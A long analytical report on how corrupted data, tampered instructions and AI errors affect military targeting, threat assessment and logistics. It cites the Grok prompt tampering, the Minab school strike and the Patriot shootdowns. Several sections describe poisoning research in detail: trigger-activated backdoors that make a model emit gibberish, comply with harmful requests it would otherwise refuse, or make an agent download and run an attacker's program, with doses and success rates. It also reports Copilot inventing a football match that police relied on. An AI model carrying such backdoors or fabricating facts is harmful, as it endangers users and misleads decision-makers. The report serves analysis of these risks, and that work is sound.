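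Sharing data increases the number of people affected by a fault in it. The U.S. Naval Institute article advises against using one dataset for several projects, because a fault would reach every machine trained on it. Human-kept records have a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same sources, so both may reason from the same corrupted data. An analyst who compares a summary with the database it came from is therefore not checking it independently.

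### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 a single edit to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its replies to posts across the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's statement that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In 404 Media's example, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

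xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed it and promised checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, so whatever it repaired then did not prevent a second one three months later. It has since published the instructions.

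If xAI's account is right, someone with inside access tampered with Grok's reply bot on X without poisoning data or retraining the model. The account is the company's own, though, and covers only that bot, so it doesn't show that other versions of Grok, such as those the Pentagon uses, shared the edited text.

The edit was also unusually easy to notice because the replies were public and plainly off the subject, and thousands of people could compare them. If someone changed a ministry's assistant so that it played down one country's objections in its summaries, each summary would still look reasonable, and few people would see more than one.

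### How many documents a hidden fault takes

Poisoning a model's training data is slower and less certain than editing its instructions, but an outsider can attempt it. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, so as training sets grew, the attack would soon require more text than anyone could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models generally received more clean text, as they would in practice. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

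The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If success depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the examples used to fine-tune a finished model, and the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

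The result is important but narrower than it appears from the headline number. Gibberish would deny an operations room an answer without misleading anyone. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a fault planted in pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the realistic later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further clean training gradually weakened the German switch. The researchers also left open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more documents, and state that they had not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

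In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three stages of clean training to produce an agent that does tasks by running commands on a user's computer. When triggered, the planted fault made the agent issue a command that would download and run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type during normal work.

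The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

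Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. Their scores on general benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. At the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and clean ones 58.3 per cent.

The 92.7 per cent figure is based on 32 attempts. That makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but an average success rate as low as 8 per cent per attempt could produce the same figure. The dose was also large, at 0.1 per cent of the text. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005 per cent with 2,500 documents, so this is about half a million. When they cut the dose to 2,500 documents, using the rare string, success fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. They did not try the smaller dose with the file path. So 250 documents can make a model produce nonsense, but neither experiment shows that 250 could make an agent take a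 chosen harmful action after realistic training.

Larger models may be more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tested, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. That expectation extrapolates from models of up to 4 billion parameters to models that are orders of magnitude larger.

### Changing what a model treats as true

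An attacker may want a model to always favour a false claim, with no trigger. Larger models seem to resist this better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the planted preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

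This finding may be compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, even though the two look like opposites. Clean training rarely includes an attacker's trigger, so it does little to remove the behavior that the trigger sets off. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which later training constantly adjusts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Graf and colleagues' models were very small.

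Planted text also has to reach the training set. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text in web page comments would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for a person but feasible for automated software.

Even if a model learns the false claim, the claim may not change many of its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false claims about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, using 1,000 statements for each claim. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. This procedure selected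 the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after the same amount of truthful training.

That gap hinders an attacker who wants a particular decision, but it doesn't make the models safe to use. Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points but chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so many of its extra mistakes were not the planted error. Those mistakes can harm an institution as much as the planted error can.

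Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. The claim appeared in seven of nine public briefings. The false posts made up less than 2 per cent of this extra training text, but the text was a small, concentrated set given to a finished model. A slight influence on a huge pretraining set might have much less effect.

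Other experiments also suggest that general damage is easier to cause than a chosen falsehood. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports that replacing 0.001 per cent of training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 per cent to flip just over 55 per cent of answers from a specific fact to its false counterpart. They call those ratios moderate, but few outsiders could achieve them. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't show how much harder targeting is.

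### Who wants to do this

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' military AI so that it misidentifies American equipment or misreads the battlefield. He proposes doing this as covert action, which requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress, and argues that it could begin in peacetime, long before the effect is needed. His views are not US policy.

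Conti writes that poisoning may make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it. He thinks the surest method, though also the hardest and riskiest, is to use an engineer inside the adversary's programme. He also warns that the United States is especially vulnerable to poisoning because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

He counts lost confidence as a benefit in itself, because commanders who distrust their targeting software might return to slower human methods. On this reasoning, poisoning could succeed without producing a wrong target. A believable rumour of poisoning might have some of the same effect.

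Evidence that other states intend to poison military AI is more indirect. Hershkovitz lists governments, their proxies, criminals and insiders among those with the motive and means, and describes the Russian-linked Pravda network, which plants false news where AI systems may pick it up. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records reports of a covert trade in poisoning AI models, but the entry is a machine-written summary of news coverage. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues by analogy with Sandworm, a Russian hacking group that attacked Ukraine's power grid, and concludes that "only the target has changed". The grid attack shows that a state was willing to sabotage systems that operators relied on, but it doesn't show that a state can corrupt what a model learns, which is a different technical problem.

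### The sceptical case

A sceptic would first argue that a classified system is hard to tamper with. Its records, document stores and instructions sit on closed networks, so reaching them generally takes a spy or a serious breach. An adversary with that access has other options, such as stealing war plans, and may not want to risk discovery by altering a database.

This argument is strong for instructions and records, but weaker for training data. The language models that armed forces now run on classified networks are largely commercial products, which their developers trained on public text before they reached those networks. A closed network doesn't remove a fault the model already contains, but it makes the fault harder to exploit, because the attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input and can't easily see whether it worked. Decoys, which armies have long used, need no access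 to the network.

The attacker also has to cause a particular harmful action. The experiments most relevant to this used half a million documents or had low success rates, and the planted falsehoods in Tian and Rizoiu's game mostly failed to produce the intended choice. An adversary would have to plant the material before training, without knowing which model an armed force would later buy or what further training it would receive. Hu and colleagues' attack worked without similar knowledge of the later training, but its payload was a fixed command. They did not show that an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to circumstances, which would be necessary to make a model understate the strength of a particular brigade.

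The public record also seems to contain no confirmed military cases of data poisoning. Hershkovitz calls it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of his four main real-world examples is military. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Two are demonstrations by researchers, one on web datasets and one on forecasts of drug doses, and the fourth is the Pravda network.

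That absence is hard to interpret. A government that discovered such an attack would probably keep it secret, and one that missed it might record the result as an ordinary error. But the public record would look the same if states had tried poisoning and found it too unreliable, or had decided that decoys, bribery and conventional hacking were cheaper.

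## Threat assessments and targeting

A threat assessment can report a harmless object as a threat, which is a false alarm, or miss a real threat. An image classifier's cut-off score sets the balance between these two errors. Lowering the cut-off catches more real threats but raises more false alarms. Without a better classifier or better pictures, an armed force can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

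The right cut-off for treating something as a threat depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. An air-defence crew that ignores a real missile may die within a minute, so it has reason to tolerate false alarms. A planner choosing buildings to bomb next week usually loses little by dropping a doubtful one. The cut-off should also depend on how rare real threats are, because even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms when almost everything in view is harmless.

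### The Patriot losses of 2003

Automated settings in the US air-defence system Patriot contributed to three deaths over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

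The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Nobody had tampered with the system. The misclassification was mostly an ordinary error, because the jet happened to fit the rules the software's designers had written.

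The crews relied on that classification because the Army had trained them to. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to deliberate. But the board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the war and only nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false attacks alongside the nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would have caused nearly a third of its alarms.

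Narrower criteria, a working transponder or a quick call to a headquarters with other radars might have saved the Tornado. The crew's decision to fire was still understandable, because they believed a missile was coming at them. The board also judged Patriot's defence against real ballistic missiles a success, so criteria narrow enough to spare every friendly aircraft might have led to deaths elsewhere.

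### Missed threats

An analyst can check the image of an object that software has flagged and record the mistake if the supposed launcher turns out to be a bus. But if the software misses a real launcher, analysts have nothing to review, and the armed force may learn of the mistake only when the launcher fires.

Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real threats. It normally flags 90 of the threats and 200 harmless objects. Then someone corrupts it so that it flags only 60 of the threats. Reviewers now receive 260 flagged objects instead of 290, and they could easily attribute the drop to a quiet day. An office that kept careful records might notice that the share of real threats among flagged objects had fallen from 31 to 23 per cent, but that could also happen if the enemy had fewer launchers in the area.

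To measure the misses directly, the office would have to search the objects the software dismissed. A random sample of 500 would contain, on average, two of the 40 missed threats, and about one sample in eight would contain none. Analysts checking that sample would also have to look at nearly twice as many objects as the software had flagged. An office that adopted the software because it was short of analysts is unlikely to do this every day.

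An attack on a US command post in Kuwait shows how a missed threat can look to the people in danger. Published accounts describe a radar that failed to detect the drone and do not attribute the failure to AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, soldiers at Port Shuaiba had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38, a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their helmets and returned to work. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof and killed six of them. No alarm had sounded, according to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Army's investigation carried by The Straits Times.

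The Army had moved the operations centre to the port partly because it assessed that a commercial site would deter Iran from attacking. In CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, soldiers said they had seen pre-war intelligence placing the location on an Iranian target list. If they are right, some people knew of the threat, but that morning's warning did not include it. An empty radar picture can mean that there is no drone or that the radar can't see it, and the soldiers who heard the all-clear could not tell which.

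An adversary who could tamper with a classifier would often prefer omissions to false alarms. Omissions hide the adversary's own forces and give reviewers nothing to question, while each false alarm is another chance for reviewers to notice a pattern. Major Conti's proposal to make enemy AI misidentify American equipment could produce such omissions. False alarms are probably overrepresented in the public record because they are easier to notice. A strike on the wrong building leaves witnesses and rubble, but a launcher that nobody noticed and that never fired leaves nothing to report.

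### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The targeting record listed the building as belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The most detailed account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry, and nobody outside the government can yet check their account against the inquiry's report.

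The record was right in 2013, when the school building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base shared one compound. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence separated them by 2016. The watchtowers near the building had gone, and the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Commercial satellite images from 2018 also showed play markings on the ground. The naval buildings on the same block remained a lawful military target, as Just Security points out, so the mistake concerned only the school building.

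At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) instead reports that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that an analyst noticed them and a separate tool stored the note, so the two articles probably describe the same event. The US government therefore already had the information it needed to correct the record, which makes this a case of neglect.

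The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, labelled the school building a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. The data was old, and officers at Centcom used it to create the coordinates. The Times reports that intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It also reports that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had not made Iran's navy a top priority.

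CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", and Cohen's sources say this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, citing CNN, says analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. This order made some sense because a mobile launcher's location can be out of date within an hour, but buildings change use too, and much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old.

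The planners were also in a hurry. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. The officials say the school site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

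No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site before the strike. This was partly because Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. The command had also decided not to involve the group in planning. A civilian-harm review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings and assessed who was present, which could have identified the school.

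Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and for spotting faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They add that users' understanding of tools such as Maven often comes to differ from the contract.

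If the target-development platform was warning about old records, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to do so. Commanders may have seen the alerts and decided to proceed, while people later in the process saw an approved target and assumed that software had checked it, but no published account confirms this. Reviewers reportedly remained confident in the military classification at every stage, as would be expected if they were all reading the same record.

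Analysts should have been able to recheck every target before the war began. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare a recent satellite image with the record, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or 25 people working one ten-hour day. The 15 minutes is a guess, and some buildings look the same whatever their use, though this one had a playground. The Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with commands such as Centcom.

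### How far AI was responsible

Public reporting describes neglected data. It contains no evidence of tampering and does not show that AI chose the school as a target. A human-maintained record listed the building as military before Maven processed it, and people approved the strike. Maven may have influenced how high the site ranked, since the Pentagon was using it to generate and prioritise targets, but nobody has published the ranking or explained how Maven produced it.

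Officials appear to have changed their emphasis. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, and officials told the Times that new technology was probably not to blame. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were citing overreliance on AI. Both explanations can be true, since an intelligence error could have produced the wrong label and overreliance on AI could explain why so few people questioned it.

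The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". As at Minab, people relied on an old record and each assumed that somebody else had checked it.

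The software probably added speed and another step at which people could assume a check had happened. If planners had needed hours for each list, they might have proposed fewer targets, and a small site that was not a priority for the DIA might not have been among the first day's targets. They might still have bombed it, since Iran's navy was high on Centcom's list. Palantir is probably right that the government was responsible for maintaining the record, but that doesn't settle whether its product made people less inclined to check.

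### The dead, and the unreleased report

Published death tolls for Minab differ, and most sources do not explain how they counted.

| Who gave the toll | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen, for CNN |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
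| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The Iranian state media total is 26 higher than Amnesty's, but it includes 48 more children and 22 fewer adults, so the two sources also disagree about who the victims were. A United Nations fact-finding mission also put the toll at more than 150, according to the Hindustan Times. The totals from outside Iran are similar, but some may draw on the same lists of names.

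The Pentagon knew early on that it was probably responsible for the strike. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a strike hit. The third stage, a fuller review of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources call that delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage. That investigation's findings reached Centcom in April, and the official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed more study.

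The delay may have done practical harm. Cohen's sources say that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders who could have used it to avoid mistakes were still launching strikes. Other records in the same database may have been as old, and the people best placed to find them did not have this information.

Human rights investigators have published conclusions without waiting for the Pentagon's. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment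 on it.

In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect, because the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections.

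### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi (2026) tried to examine a larger number of strikes, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the US military brought Maven's image-recognition models to an airbase in Somalia where its special forces were stationed. The counts below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

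| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The rise in harmful strikes from one in seven to one in five is based on small numbers, roughly nine before and a little over 30 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about one time in four.

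Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Around the same time, his administration loosened the requirement that US forces have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either of these last two changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike without any AI. The Intercept acknowledges these factors and says that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

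The article's headline claim is more modest, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures contain no such evidence, but they could not have shown a benefit even if there was one. If Maven had prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more, the totals would still have risen. A better test would compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent, or use the military's record of which strikes the software informed. That record could also help test Palantir's claim to The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

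Manson's book *Project Maven*, which the article draws on, reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there (Shabibi, 2026, in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article). Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, which may have made it an attractive place to try out unproven software.

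The article also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander relied on that detection and called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

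If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The false alarm was the judgement that the people in it were a threat, and nothing in the article suggests that Maven made that judgement. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, so the commander may have had little to check the judgement against. The military's own count of harmful strikes would not include this false alarm, so an estimate of Maven's error rate based on official records would be too low.

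### The football match that never happened

A false threat assessment can also do damage outside war. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false reference.

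The error was ordinary. The safety committee relied on the police, who relied on a sentence from an AI assistant that nobody had checked against a fixture list. Such a check would have taken about a minute and would not have depended on the assistant. Nobody died, but law-abiding supporters lost the chance to attend the match, and the affair badly damaged confidence in the force.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the home secretary in January 2026 and found several other inaccuracies in the police evidence. He attributed the force's conduct largely to confirmation bias, concluding that it had sought evidence for a ban it already favoured. The invented match was therefore only one of several flaws in the evidence, and removing it might not have changed the decision. An officer who wanted a ban had less reason to check the match, though a tired or neutral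 officer might also have missed the error.

Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told Parliament that the police had overstated the threat from the Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them from people in the area. The invented match was easier to expose than the understated threat, because anyone could check whether the match had taken place. To discover the understatement, a committee member would have needed to know what other intelligence the police held.

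The force also lost track of where its claim had come from. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs in early January that his officers had not used AI and had found the match through an ordinary web search. He corrected this in a letter dated 12 January, after learning that the source was Copilot. He retired within days, after Mahmood said she had lost confidence in him. By then the invented match had appeared in an intelligence file and gone before a safety committee and a parliamentary inquiry.

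## Logistics and maintenance

A forecast that the army will need 92 of a certain part next week is hard to check. Nobody knows the true figure until the week is over, and even sound forecasts are off by some amount. A supply system can therefore run on corrupted figures for some time and still look normal.

Armed forces use AI in supply mainly to forecast demand, predict failures, choose routes and set priorities. A demand forecast estimates the quantity of each item that units will order, based on past orders and sometimes other data such as maintenance schedules. Failure prediction uses sensor readings and repair histories to estimate when a part will wear out, so mechanics can replace it before it breaks. Routing software compares ways of moving cargo by time, fuel and danger. When parts are scarce, other software ranks who should get them first. The planner typically receives a number,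 a date or a ranked list and approves an order based on it.

### The Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies the US military with most of its consumable items, from clothing and fuel to repair parts. Reece (2025) reports in *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* that the agency has more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use. Their tasks include planning for demand and identifying vendors that might supply counterfeit parts.

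According to *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), the agency's first machine-learning project to change real decisions predicted how long vendors take to deliver. The model, a random forest that combines the estimates of many decision trees, was trained on ten years of purchasing records. In March 2025 the agency used the model's predictions to change about 165,000 vendor lead times. The agency expects these changes to cut the error in its lead-time estimates by 32 days.

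Planners did not accept every recommendation. Bella says they made exceptions where too few people supported a change, and that some of the resistance arose because it is hard to work out how such models reach their answers. This also limits how much a review can achieve, because a planner who can't see why the model shortened a lead time has little to check it against besides his own experience of the supplier.

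Demand forecasting leaves more room for improvement. The agency has relied on five statistical methods that each use a single variable, such as past demand. Bella reports that repeating past demand is 50 per cent accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast. In July 2025 the agency revived a machine-learning project from 2019. In simulations covering 50,000 items, that project had raised accuracy by 3.5 per cent and cut the value of over-forecasts by $102 million.

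A model doesn't have to be very good to beat a method that does worse than copying old figures. Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, made a similar argument in February 2026, in remarks the agency published: "We are already making decisions based on imperfect data". His argument works well for ordinary error, which planners can measure by comparing old forecasts with later orders, but less well for tampering.

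### A system that stops and a system that skews

If an ordering system shuts down, the people who need parts notice quickly. They can phone suppliers and issue what is on the shelf while technicians repair the software. If the system keeps running on skewed figures, orders and deliveries stay on schedule, but the trucks carry slightly too little.

In a hypothetical case, units use 100 of a part each week, but planners order only 92 because the forecast is too low. The depot makes up the missing 8 from a spare stock of 60, which runs out after 7.5 weeks. Extra parts take 12 weeks to arrive, so even a planner who discovered the mistake on the first day could not prevent a shortage. Units would be 36 parts short by the time the extra order arrived, or 96 short if the planner noticed only when the spare stock ran out.

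Random variation in demand makes the mistake harder to notice. Suppose weekly demand has a standard deviation of 12 parts, so it typically differs from its average by about that much, and each week's variation is independent of the last. The total gap between demand and forecast grows by an average of 8 parts a week, but its standard deviation grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of weeks. After 8 weeks it is 12 × √8, or about 34 parts. The table shows what happens on average if the planner's alarm sounds when the gap reaches two standard deviations.

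| Week | Accumulated gap | Spare stock | Standard deviation of the total | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 28 left | 24 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 short | 34 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 72 | 12 short | 36 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 96 | 36 short | 42 | 2.3 |

The stock runs out before the alarm goes off, though in about 45 per cent of cases random variation would push the gap above the alarm level at week 8. A more sensitive alarm would help, but it would also go off for many sound forecasts among the thousands of parts a depot holds.

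The example assumes that nobody updates the forecast. A system that learns from recent orders might correct an 8 per cent error in a frequently ordered item fairly quickly if it records the parts that units request. If it records the parts that the depot issues instead, it will log 92 a week once the spares have gone, and the forecast will look exactly right.

A wrong lead time can do more damage than a wrong demand figure. If the system assumes 12 weeks for a delivery that takes 16, every order arrives four weeks late, and units that use 100 parts a week end up 400 short. DLA's lead-time model prompted 165,000 changes, which gives an idea of how many orders a faulty model could affect, though nothing suggests that this one was faulty.

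### Skewing a number in the laboratory

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, provided early evidence that poisoned data can skew a predicted quantity as well as a label. They used records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong dose. Their models predicted a weekly dose by linear regression, which adds up weighted factors such as a patient's genes and other medicines. They drew 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients, then added false records to the training data at rates between 4 and 20 per cent.

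At 20 per cent, one common type of model changed its predicted dose by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth of them. At 8 per cent, it changed the dose by 75 per cent for half of the patients.

A supply office would probably soon notice errors that large, such as the forecast for a part jumping from 100 to 239. Jagielski and colleagues designed the attack to cause as much error as possible across all patients, and left attacks on chosen predictions to later work. Hershkovitz cites the study as showing the effect of "small, targeted changes", but the study did not test targeted changes.

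The study also tested a defence called TRIM, which fits the model repeatedly and each time drops the records that fit worst. TRIM usually kept the average squared error within 1 per cent of its unpoisoned level. For the invented part, whose normal squared error is 12² = 144, an extra 1 per cent would mean a steady error of only 1.2 parts a week. TRIM's mathematical guarantee is looser, and allows squared error to rise by a quarter, or 36, if the planted records number a fifth of the genuine ones. That is enough for a steady error of 6 parts a week, not far below the 8 that emptied the shelf.

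*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), a follow-up, examined something closer to a subtle skew. It found that poisoning just 2 per cent of the samples cut the number of patients given an acceptable dose by up to 22 per cent. A newer version of the defence significantly reduced the harm.

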